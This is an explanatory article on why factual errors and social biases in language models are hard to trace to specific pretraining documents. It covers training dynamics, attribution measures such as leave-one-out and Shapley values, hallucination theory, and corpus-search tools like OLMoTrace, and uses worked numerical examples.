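# Why biased or erroneous pretraining data are hard to trace to failures in downstream models

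## How models learn from pretraining data, and what tracing a failure means

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predicts how a text will continue. It acquires most of its knowledge from a very large collection of text called the training corpus. Some of that text is wrong, and much of it is biased in how it depicts men and women or people of different races. When a chatbot later gives a false date of birth, or writes a thinner résumé for a woman than for a man, the corpus is a likely cause. Finding the responsible part of it is hard because training changes billions of numbers inside the model and leaves no record of how each document changed them.

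### How a model learns from a sentence

Developers train a model by having it guess the next word, over and over, in text that already contains the answer. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which is a word or a piece of one.) Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, take the opening "So long and thanks for". In their simplified example the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The loss measures how poor the guess was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next:

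loss = −log p(next word)

The loss is about 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and about 2.53 if it continues with "that". It would be zero if the model had given the right word a probability of 1.

The probabilities come out of a long calculation on the preceding words and on the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. For each weight, calculus yields the rate at which the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. The full list of these rates is the gradient. One training step moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

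new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

The step makes "all" slightly more probable after those five words. It also shifts predictions in other contexts, usually by very little, because the same weights take part in many calculations. Developers average the loss over a batch of passages before each step, so each update combines the contributions of all the passages in the batch. The next batch starts from the altered weights, so each update depends on the earlier ones. By the end of training, the value of any one weight is its random starting value plus a very long series of small changes.

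A model learns both facts and prejudices this way. Jurafsky and Martin list several practice sentences, including one that says Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own* and another that begins "The professor said that he". A model can learn a fact about literature from the first. The second is not false, but a model that sees many sentences like it may come to associate professors with men. Nothing in the procedure enforces truth, because the loss falls whenever the model predicts the text better, and a mistaken sentence counts as much as a correct one.

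### From corpus to product

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and it uses the full corpus. Most of the text comes from the web, and developers add books, encyclopedias, academic papers and computer code. Before training, they remove duplicates, boilerplate and pages that an automatic classifier scores as low-quality or offensive.

Companies keep the rest of the path secret for most commercial models. The Allen Institute for AI has published an unusually full account of how it trains its own. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens from 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, repeating some of the higher-quality material. After training the model on this mix, they trained it on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering, a stage they call midtraining, and then on long documents.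 The result is a pretrained model, or base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Post-training is the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or a specialised system. In post-training, Olmo 3 first learned to imitate good replies to requests (supervised fine-tuning), then trained on pairs of replies in which one was better than the other (preference tuning), and finally trained on problems where correct answers were rewarded (reinforcement learning). A downstream model is anything made from a pretrained model, whether by further training or just by writing instructions for it.

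Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pretraining text of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 at 23.7 terabytes and the post-training data of the whole Olmo 3 family at 180 gigabytes, a ratio of about 130 to 1. The stages also overlap in content. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining mix, so a habit that seems to come from post-training may have begun earlier.

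The company that runs a finished product usually puts a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, before everything the user types. The one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ran to 1,700 words, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Many products also fetch web pages while they answer. A reply reflects all of this as well as the model's training, so pretraining data is only one possible cause of a bad one. Outsiders often cannot examine that data. Ettinger and colleagues point out that many models are released without their pretraining data, even when anyone may download their weights.

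### Answers with and without an address

If a database such as a library catalogue gives the wrong year for a book, a librarian can find the record, see who entered it and change it, and every later query will return the new year. A pretrained model has no such record. If the model has learned the year at all, that information is spread over weights that also serve many other purposes.

Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, stated the difficulty early. They noted that BERT, a Google language model from 2018, could fill in "pound" as the currency of the United Kingdom, yet its knowledge was implicit in the network's parameters (another word for weights), which made it hard to determine what the network had stored and where. Their alternative was a model that looks things up. For a question x, REALM first retrieves a document z from a collection such as Wikipedia, then predicts the answer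 y from the question and the document together:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z, x) · p(z | x), summed over the documents z

The factor p(z | x) is the probability of retrieving document z given the input x, and p(y | z, x) is the probability of the answer y given both the document and the input. Google's *REALM* (2020), a blog post about the system, gives the example of a sentence stating that the musician Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence. A reader who doubts the birthplace can look up that sentence, and an editor can correct it.

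Retrieval, however, makes only part of the answer traceable to a source. The factor p(y | z, x) still comes from pretrained weights, and REALM even includes an empty document for cases where the model doesn't need to look anything up. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) again lists expensive updates and hard-to-trace provenance as problems for models that work from their weights alone.

### Factual errors and social bias

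A factual error is a false statement that a model presents as true. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (noyb, 2024) describes an ordinary case, in which ChatGPT repeatedly gave wrong answers when asked for a public figure's birthday. noyb, a European privacy-rights group, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and Fortune (2024) identified the public figure as Max Schrems, the group's founder. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date. It could block replies to prompts containing his name, but only by suppressing all information about him, and it did not disclose where the date had come from.

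Social bias is a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats people according to group, such as gender or race. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) had ChatGPT write and evaluate résumés. Dylan Walsh reported for the University of California that, across nearly 40,000 of these résumés, the women were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had less work experience, and that ChatGPT rated older male applicants as better qualified. US Census figures show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce.

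A wrong birthday may appear on a handful of pages that an investigator could find, read and correct. The age gap can't be traced to particular pages in this way. Guilbeault and colleagues found women portrayed as younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. One of their collections, drawn from the film site IMDb, pairs photographs with the celebrities' real ages, and the women in it were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. The skew would remain even if every entry were accurate, because it comes from who appears and how often.

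The same researchers found the association in nine language models. In GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019, social categories more strongly associated with men also tended to be associated with older people, with a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match. The pattern therefore appears in both online media and language models, but this does not establish that the media produced the models' bias. In ChatGPT's case, post-training could also have widened or narrowed the gap.

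The contrast between errors and biases has exceptions. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian user whom ChatGPT falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his children. The reply correctly gave his home town and the number and gender of his children. If the crime was invented, as noyb maintains, there may be no document describing it, and the model presumably assembled the story from text about other people. ChatGPT has since begun to search the web when asked who someone is, and the false story has stopped appearing. noyb warns that the incorrect data may still be in the model, in which case the web search hides the error without correcting it.

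Some biases may come partly from text that is missing from the training data. Jurafsky and Martin note that automatic filters for offensive language wrongly flag harmless writing in African American English. A model could serve speakers of that dialect worse because a filter had removed their writing, and a search of the remaining corpus would find no document that caused the problem.

Even so, the difference affects what researchers can study. To test tracing methods in *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) chose facts and grammatical patterns that plausibly depend on specific training examples. They needed properties they could remove by filtering the corpus, and a property that emerges from many examples in combination may survive any filter.

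### Three questions in one

In any of these cases, asking "Where did this come from?" combines three questions that can have different answers.

Tracing a failure may mean finding documents that contain the model's claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls this corroborative attribution. One test is whether a reader could fairly put "according to this document" in front of the model's statement. The document need not have been in the training data. For example, a lawyer who wants to know whether a machine-drafted filing follows local law needs a supporting source, wherever it comes from.

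Tracing a failure may also mean finding which documents changed the model's output. Worledge and colleagues call this contributive attribution, and methods that score training examples by how much they contributed are usually called training data attribution. An example's contribution is commonly defined as how the output would differ if the model had trained without it. A document can score highly without containing the claim in the output. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on factual questions, using models of up to 8 billion weights. Keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, while the paper's gradient-based method was better at finding passages that move the model towards its answer. Many of the passages that moved the model also stated the fact, but others only reinforced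 expectations about common names or the type of answer. The two kinds of passage overlapped more as models grew and trained on more text, so results from small models may exaggerate the difference between them.

Someone tracing an error needs both answers. Worledge and colleagues observe that a list of influential documents can include texts unrelated to the content of the output, so the investigator still has to find out which of them contain the misinformation. A list of documents that agree or disagree with the output does little to explain why the model produced it.

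People with a grievance usually want a repair, so the remaining question is which documents someone would have to remove or correct to make the failure go away. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would reverse a particular decision. They had in mind people who contest automatic decisions, such as a student given a poor grade by an essay-marking program. In one case, a classifier had labelled a favourable film review as negative. Their method traced the mistake to a single training review, an unfavourable one that also mentioned sex and drugs, and predicted that the label would flip without it.

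The method found a set for nearly 80% of the film reviews but only about 10% of the essays, and the sets often contained dozens or hundreds of examples. These tests used logistic regression, a simple classifier that suits the underlying mathematics. Language models are far more complex. The researchers caution that several sets may each be enough to flip a decision, so the smallest set is not necessarily the only cause.

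The answers can differ in the case of the wrong birthday. Suppose five web pages give the false date, and a search of the corpus finds all five. The model's reply may come mainly from two of them that other sites have copied many times, or from pages about a different person with a similar name. Removing those two might change nothing if the other three are enough to teach the date. For the age gap in résumés, asking which document contains the claim is almost useless, and a repair would probably mean changing the balance of a large body of text. In either case, editing the corpus doesn't change a model already trained on it. The developer has to train again, which for a large model costs too much to do for every complaint.

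### Who needs the answers

Developers want to know which data to fix or leave out next time, and owners of texts want credit or payment for what a model learned from their work. Auditors have to judge whether a system treats people fairly and who is accountable if it does not. In *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) cite a program for predicting reoffending that wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk at twice the rate of white defendants. They add that even basic questions about such systems can be very difficult to answer, such as whether the training data supports a prediction. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) still describe finding the most influential training data as a fundamental open problem.

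People harmed by an output have the most direct claim. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires personal data to be accurate and gives individuals the right to have errors corrected and to learn where the data came from. In the birthday case, noyb lawyer Maartje de Graaf argued that a company can clearly keep records of its training data and so have some idea of its sources. That is true, but records showing that a given page was in the corpus would not show whether it influenced the date ChatGPT gave.

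## Theory: why a single responsible document often does not exist

Suppose a developer had kept complete versions of the records that noyb's lawyer had in mind, covering every document, the order in which the model trained on them, and every weight change. Those records would still not show how much each document contributed to a wrong birthday.

### Why the weights do not divide into shares

In the simplest form of training, the steps add up to a long sum:

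θ_T = θ_0 − Σ η_t g_t(θ_{t−1}), summed over the steps t = 1 to T

Here θ_0 denotes the starting weights, θ_T the final weights, η_t the size of step t, and g_t the gradient of that step's batch. It is hard to divide this sum among documents by crediting each with its part of the steps in which it appeared, because each gradient depends on θ_{t−1}, the weights that every earlier document helped to set.

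A hypothetical model has one weight, θ, which starts at 0, and trains on two documents. Document A has the loss ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. Document B has the loss ½(θ − 3)², which is lowest at θ = 3. With a step size of 0.5, each training step moves θ halfway to the value that minimizes the current document's loss.

| Order | Weight after each step | Change during A's step | Final weight without A | A's effect on the final weight |
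|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5, then 1.75 | +0.5 | 1.5 | +0.25 |
| B, then A | 1.5, then 1.25 | −0.25 | 1.5 | −0.25 |

When A comes first, its step raises the weight by 0.5, but the final weight is only 0.25 higher than it would have been without A, because B's step then starts closer to 3 and moves the weight less. When A comes last, it lowers the weight.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give the general rule. Let r_t be the rate at which the weights after step t would change as someone gradually took document k out of the training data. Then

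r_t = (I − η_t H_t) r_{t−1} + (η_t / B) × (gradient of document k)

The last term applies only when document k is in the batch, which contains B documents. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged, and H_t is the batch's Hessian, the matrix that describes how the loss curves around the current weights. The factor (I − η_t H_t) carries the document's earlier effect through the current step. In the one-weight example, the factor equals 0.5, so the step on document B halves the effect of document A. In a language model, the factor is an enormous matrix that differs at every step and depends on the other documents in the batch. Over a long run, those documents can shrink, enlarge or redirect an early effect.

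Actual training mixes documents' contributions further. Many language models are trained with Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients, so an update includes gradients from earlier batches as well as the current one. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) counts these averages as part of the state that passes from one training step to the next.

### Leave-one-out, group and Shapley effects

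Because a model's weights can't be separated into contributions from individual documents, researchers compare whole models trained on different data. Let b(S) be the probability that a model trained on a set of documents S repeats a certain error, and let D be the full corpus.

- The leave-one-out effect of document i is b(D) − b(D without i).
- The group effect of a set of documents G is b(D) − b(D without G).
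- The Shapley value of document i is the average of b(S with i) − b(S) over every order in which one could add the documents, where S is the set already added when i's turn comes.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. The values of all the documents add up to the total effect of the corpus, and two documents that always make the same difference receive the same value.

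These measures can give very different values for the same document. If a corpus contains k copies of a false birthday and the model repeats the date with probability 1 − 0.5^k, ten copies give a probability of about 0.999.

| Copies left in the corpus | Probability of the error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 |
| 9 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.969 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 |

Removing one of the ten copies lowers the probability by about 0.001, while removing all ten lowers it by 0.999. The Shapley value averages a copy's contribution over every order in which the copies could be added. The first copy added raises the probability by 0.5, the second by 0.25, and so on down to about 0.001 for the tenth. Each copy is equally likely to be in any position, so each has a Shapley value of about 0.1.

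An investigator who tests the copies one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. The ten leave-one-out effects add up to about 0.01, or 1% of the copies' combined effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd report the same pattern in earlier research, where a group of related training examples generally affects a prediction by much more than the sum of their individual effects. A Shapley value of 0.1 could be a fair basis for dividing blame or payment among ten publishers, but it doesn't predict the result of deleting one page. The group effect is the relevant number for a repair, and the group has to be complete, because a model trained with one remaining copy still gives the wrong date half the time.

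An error can also require several documents together. Suppose a model confuses two people with similar names only if it has trained on a page about each of them. Removing either page prevents the error, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 1. These effects add up to 2, although there is only one error, while the Shapley value of each page is 0.5. Both pages may be accurate, and it makes little sense to ask which one was responsible.

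Calculating exact effects also requires training many models. Measuring every leave-one-out effect takes one training run for each document, plus one for the full corpus. The Shapley value requires a model for every possible subset of documents, which is 1,024 models for ten documents and more than a million for twenty.

### Randomness between training runs

All these definitions assume that a given corpus always produces the same model. In practice, developers start from random weights and shuffle the data, so two runs on identical text produce different models. The small effect of one copy is hard to distinguish from these unrelated differences.

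Suppose the probability of the error in the birthday example varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. An investigator trains n models on all ten copies and n models on nine, then compares the averages. The standard error of the difference is 0.01 × √(2/n). For the effect of one copy to equal two standard errors, n must be about 840, so testing one document takes about 1,680 complete training runs. Even then, about half of such tests would miss the effect. A single pair of runs would be enough to show the effect of removing all ten copies.

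Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise in small image classifiers. From a training set of 150 handwritten digits, they removed each image in turn, retrained from ten random starts, and recorded how the loss changed on each of 900 test images. For each pair of training and test images, they calculated a p-value, the probability of an average effect at least as large as the one observed if the true effect were zero. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, but the mean across pairs was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for a set of 500 small photographs.

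Most of the noise came from the random starting weights. When the researchers fixed those and varied only the composition of the batches, the mean p-value for the digits fell to 0.025. It rose again with more complex models, to 0.370 for a slightly deeper network and 0.786 for a vision transformer, an image model with an architecture like that of language models. In most of the experiments, some pairs showed a stable effect, but they were rare. The datasets were tiny, and a mean p-value combines pairs that have a clear effect with pairs whose effect is lost in the noise, so the figures do not carry over to language models. Still, the rise with model complexity gives little reason to expect less noise there.

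Mlodozeniec and colleagues are more hopeful about this problem. They treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and ask how the distribution shifts when someone removes an example. In their view, leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", because the effect exists and enough runs would reveal it. Their approach can also detect effects that barely change the average. In an artificial curve-fitting task, removing one data point moved the average prediction the most, while removing another left the average almost unchanged but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Similarly, a document could make an error vary more across runs without making it more common overall.

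### The average run and the run that took place

Whether the differences between runs count as noise depends on what the investigator wants to know. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, separates two questions that it says researchers often confuse. The first is what would happen if the developer left a document out, reshuffled the rest and trained again. The second is how the document affected the specific model that came out of the actual run, with its actual data order. The answers differ partly because data that comes later in training has more influence. In the one-weight example, B adds 1.25 to the final weight when it comes last and 0.75 when it comes first.

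Document A is a more extreme case. It raises the final weight by 0.25 in one order and lowers it by 0.25 in the other, so its average effect is zero even though it changes the result of both runs.

Ilyas and Engstrom express the distinction as a formula. Suppose a method predicts how a model will behave after some change to its training data. Its average squared error over many retrainings has two parts:

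average squared error = (prediction − average behaviour)² + variance of the behaviour between runs

A better method can reduce the first part but not the variance, which comes from the random elements of training and not from any document. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore propose fixing the starting weights and the data order, so that only the training data can change the result. This removes the variance and makes an exact answer about that one model possible in principle.

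A developer deciding what to leave out of the next corpus needs to know how documents affect the average training run, because the next model will have different starting weights and see the data in a different order. Max Schrems's complaint concerned a product already in use, so the relevant run was the one that produced it. Only OpenAI could reconstruct that run, because doing so requires the exact data, data order and starting weights.

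Correctly identifying the data that influenced one training run may also be useless for the next. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models, with 86 million and 152 million weights, on web text and arithmetic. They scored 512-token blocks of training data by their effect on the model's loss on unseen arithmetic problems. Over short stretches of training, the scores closely predicted the effect of removing blocks and retraining from the same checkpoint. They then scored the same blocks in runs with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser. The rankings were almost uncorrelated between runs, with coefficients from −0.01 to 0.09.

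### Errors without a false document

Redundancy and randomness make a faulty document hard to identify, and some errors don't come from a faulty document at all. Kalai and Vempala proved a result of this kind in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

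The argument starts by assuming that every statement in the training data is true. A model could then avoid all errors by always saying "I don't know" or by reciting its training text. Neither model would do what pretraining aims at, which is to match the probabilities of a whole language, including sentences that aren't in the corpus. To see what such matching entails, Kalai and colleagues consider a test in which half the items are true statements and half are plausible false ones, drawn at random. Any language model can take this test. An item passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. They prove that

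err ≥ 2 × err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

The left side is the rate at which the model generates false statements. The term err_test is the share of test items it misjudges, |V| is the number of possible valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration, explained below. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will generate some false ones, partly because each false statement that passes has a probability above 1/|E|. If a tenth of all the false statements pass, their probabilities add up to more than a tenth, so the model generates false statements more than a tenth of the time.

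In this proof, miscalibration is calculated over all the statements whose probability under the model is above the threshold. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to those statements and their share of real text. Pretraining tends to reduce this difference, because if the total were too high or too low, rescaling the probabilities of those statements would lower the loss.

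Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern. If the corpus doesn't mention a person's birthday, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones. To estimate how often a model will face such a gap, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is also about a fifth. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the work that appeared in *Nature*, calls the probability of meeting something new the missing mass. For a corpus, the corresponding figure is the singleton rate, sr: the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

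err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, 364 for birthdays. If the singleton rate is 20%, the corpus holds a billion examples and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound comes to about 18.9%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound can't be much higher.

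The documents that the formula counts are true. They matter because their number indicates how many other facts the corpus omits, and deleting them would omit more. When Kalai and colleagues asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. If it had learned a false date from a page, it would have been more likely to repeat that date. The varying answers suggest that the model was guessing, although they don't prove that the corpus contains no false date.

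The proof has limits that matter for tracing. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions of the 2023 version, which include one statement per document and an equal chance of truth for every unseen statement. Real facts are less arbitrary, since a person's year of graduation narrows down their year of birth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of the 2023 bound becomes uninformative once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason for errors about facts that tend to appear more than once. The theorem can therefore explain ChatGPT's wrong answers about Schrems's birthday without a false source if the date is missing from the training data or appears there only once, but not if the correct date appears on many pages.

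The bound also applies only to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. A finished assistant could also decline to answer, so OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the idea that such errors are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues blame their persistence partly on how developers score models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that gives that answer. If they are right, part of the cause is a scoring rule, which a search of the pretraining corpus could not reveal.

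Other errors come from the way a model processes text. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, though the word has only one. Models receive such a word as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons step by step before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data and conclude that V3 is a worse model for the task.

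Kalai and colleagues note, however, that large corpora contain many false statements and that language models repeat some of them. An investigator with a single wrong answer usually can't tell in advance whether there is a false document to find.

### Biases without a biased document

Imagine a corpus with 1,000 accurate biographies of surgeons, 800 of them men. Each contains the sentence "The surgeon said that", followed by "he" or "she". If the model gives "he" the probability p, its average loss on that word is

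−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.8, so training moves the model towards the proportions in the corpus. Removing one man's biography lowers the best value from 0.8 to 799/999, a difference of about 0.0002. The effect is tiny because each biography adds only a small amount to the imbalance. In the birthday example, removing one of the ten copies of the false date had little effect because the other nine could replace it.

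To bring the model to even odds, the developer would have to remove 600 biographies of men or add 600 of women. Any 600 of the 800 biographies of men could be removed, so there is no reason in this calculation to blame one more than another. A product's method of selecting words can also enlarge the imbalance. If it always selects the most probable word, it will write "he" every time, even after the developer has removed 599 of the biographies of men, so tests of single documents would find no effect.

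Real corpora contain many such imbalances. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite research showing that large datasets over-represent established and dominant viewpoints. A developer with no particular document to remove can change the product's behaviour instead. Biderman and colleagues describe how OpenAI responded when its image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". The company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more diverse but left the bias in the model.

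### Asking about groups instead

These arguments rule out reliably assigning each document a share of the responsibility for a failure. Researchers can still ask what a large group of documents contributes, or what effect changing the mix of documents in the corpus would have. In the surgeon example, no single biography is responsible for the bias, but equal numbers of biographies of men and women would remove it.

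Lee and colleagues found that groups of blocks behave much more predictably than single blocks. Their arithmetic text came in four families: worked examples, single facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", procedures in words, and traces of computer code. The rankings of individual blocks changed completely between runs, but the most influential blocks kept coming from the same families. They also removed whole families and continued training, three times for each. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. It solved 126 without the single facts and 139 without the code traces.

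The test problems used the same format as the worked examples, so some of the loss may reflect unfamiliar layout rather than missing arithmetic. The models were also very small, but size alone can't explain the contrast between groups and single blocks, because that contrast held within the same experiments.

In simulations for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns varied the share of facts that appear only once. False statements became more or less frequent as the theory predicts, according to Uzunoglu and colleagues, who varied the same share in training data for materials science and genomics. Their models trained on more once-seen facts produced more correct results that were missing from the training data, such as chemical formulas with a required property. A developer who reduced the share to prevent errors might therefore also lose some useful guesses.

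To test the effect of a group of documents, an investigator must first choose the group. Lee and colleagues wrote their four families themselves and knew which family each block belonged to, but web text has no such labels. For a false birthday, the natural choice is every page that gives the false date, however it is worded. For the age gap in ChatGPT's résumés, an investigator could test film pages, news reports or job advertisements. A large effect for one of these groups would not rule out the others, because several groups can each be enough to teach the same association.

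## Searching and counting the training text

An investigator has to find every web page that gives a particular false birthday before measuring how the error affected a model. The most direct method is to search the training corpus or count how often certain words occur in it. Searches and counts show what text was available during training, but they can't establish what the model learned from it because they don't change the text or the model.

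### How OLMoTrace finds matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches the text from every stage of a model's training in seconds. It works for open models from the Allen Institute for AI, such as OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, whose training text contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

The tool relies on a kind of index called a suffix array, which a search engine named infini-gram builds in advance. A suffix is the text from any given position to the end of the corpus, and the index lists all the suffixes in alphabetical order. Suppose the whole corpus is the sentence "Woolf was born in London in 1882". Its suffixes, in order, are:

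- 1882
- born in London in 1882
- in 1882
- in London in 1882
- London in 1882
- was born in London in 1882
- Woolf was born in London in 1882

If a model writes "born in London in 1883", that phrase belongs between "born in London in 1882" and "in 1882". In an alphabetical list, the entry that shares the longest opening with a phrase is always next to the phrase's own place, so the program has to check only those two neighbours. The longest match here is "born in London in". To find the right place, the program goes to the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. About 40 such steps are enough for an index of this size. (The real index sorts tokens rather than words.)

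OLMoTrace searches the training text for matches starting at every position in the model's response. It keeps a matching stretch of text, called a span, only if that span is not part of a longer match. A span cannot run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half.

Most of these spans are everyday phrases. To pick out the distinctive ones, the tool multiplies the corpus frequencies of all the tokens in a span:

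span probability = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token n)

Three tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus give a value of one in a million, while three that each make up 0.001% give one in a million billion. Longer spans and rarer words have lower values, and the tool keeps the spans with the lowest values, one for every 20 tokens of the response. When Liu and colleagues kept the longest spans instead, the documents they retrieved were less relevant.

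For each remaining span, the tool fetches up to ten documents, choosing at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping spans and ranks the documents by BM25, using the user's prompt and the response together as the query. BM25 is a keyword score that researchers also use as a baseline for attribution methods.

Finding the spans and fetching the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds on 98 conversations, with responses averaging 458 tokens. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, after finding that its ratings correlated at 0.73 with a human expert's. In the final version, the top documents averaged 1.82, and 63% of them scored at least 2, which means they were on the right topic.

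A page can be on the right topic without having affected the response. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for it. OLMoTrace lets users quickly see where a phrase occurs in the training data. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found the same words in the data and displayed the pages, usually with a web address, so that a reader could judge the source.

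### What exact matching misses

In the Woolf example, the matched phrase doesn't include the false year. The search would lead to accurate pages about people born in London, because the model combined a common phrase with a year that the corpus doesn't give. An investigator who sees only the highlighted phrase could easily blame the wrong pages.

The limit of ten documents per span makes repairs harder. Removing a false birthday requires finding every page that gives it, and Liu and colleagues note that many documents appear more than ten times in the pretraining data. An investigator would have to query infini-gram directly, since it can count every occurrence of a phrase. The rarity filter makes social bias harder to trace. The tool is likely to discard a phrase such as "The professor said that he" because its words are common, even if the corpus contains thousands of similar phrases.

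Exact search also fails when text has been reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming identifiers, the names of variables and functions. Renaming doesn't change what the code does, but each new name interrupts the match. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed identifier. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than that method on mean reciprocal rank, a measure that equals 100% if the true source always comes first. Renaming broke the longer snippets into short pieces that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranked first.

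A fact can be worded in even more ways than code. One page may give a person's birthday in a sentence, another may list it in a table, and a third may say that the person turned 30 last Tuesday. Searching for pages that contain both the name and the date finds more of these pages than searching for one exact wording, but it also returns pages where the date refers to something else.

Searching a corpus can't find text that a filter removed from it, such as writing in African American English. An investigator who thinks to look for the dialect might notice that it is rare in what remains, but can't tell from the corpus alone how much the filter removed.

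### Comparing matches with the make-up of the corpus

When a search returns thousands of documents, researchers may draw conclusions about which sources matter most. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo-2-32B a series of moral dilemmas and traced 26,382 of its English responses with OLMoTrace's method. More than 90% of the retrieved documents came from DCLM, a single collection of web pages.

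DCLM supplies about 96% of the documents in the model's pretraining mix (2.95 billion of 3.08 billion), according to the model's technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Documents drawn at random would therefore have shown much the same apparent dependence on one source.

A fairer measure is a source's share of the matches divided by its share of the corpus. The same calculation works for training stages, using the document and token counts that Liu and colleagues give for this model.

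| Stage | Share of all documents | Share of all tokens | Share of retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 97.4% | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Midtraining | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Post-training | 0.05% | 0.03% | 2.8% |

Most matches come from pretraining data because pretraining data make up most of the corpus. Post-training data account for 2.8% of matches, which is about 50 times their share of documents.

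Even this ratio doesn't show that post-training shaped the model's moral views. Farid and colleagues point out that post-training data contain instructions and worked explanations, which resemble the model's responses in form. Some matching spans were fragments of the required answer format, such as an instruction to return only a certain kind of data. About 86% of the matching text was in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation, and only about 1% in the decision itself.

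For responses in other languages, DCLM supplied 72% to 78% of the documents for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish, but only 18% for Russian. The right comparison for each percentage is DCLM's share of the corpus text in that language, not its share of the whole corpus. If DCLM contains little Russian, the 18% could be due to chance.

Farid and colleagues also found that only about 3.1% of the tokens in English responses overlapped with retrieved text, which they interpret as a sign that the model generalises rather than copies. The figure is a minimum, because the method discards most common phrases before measuring overlap. Low overlap also doesn't rule out that the model reworded its sources. Correct and incorrect answers had almost the same overlap, which is some evidence that the model wasn't simply reciting memorised judgements.

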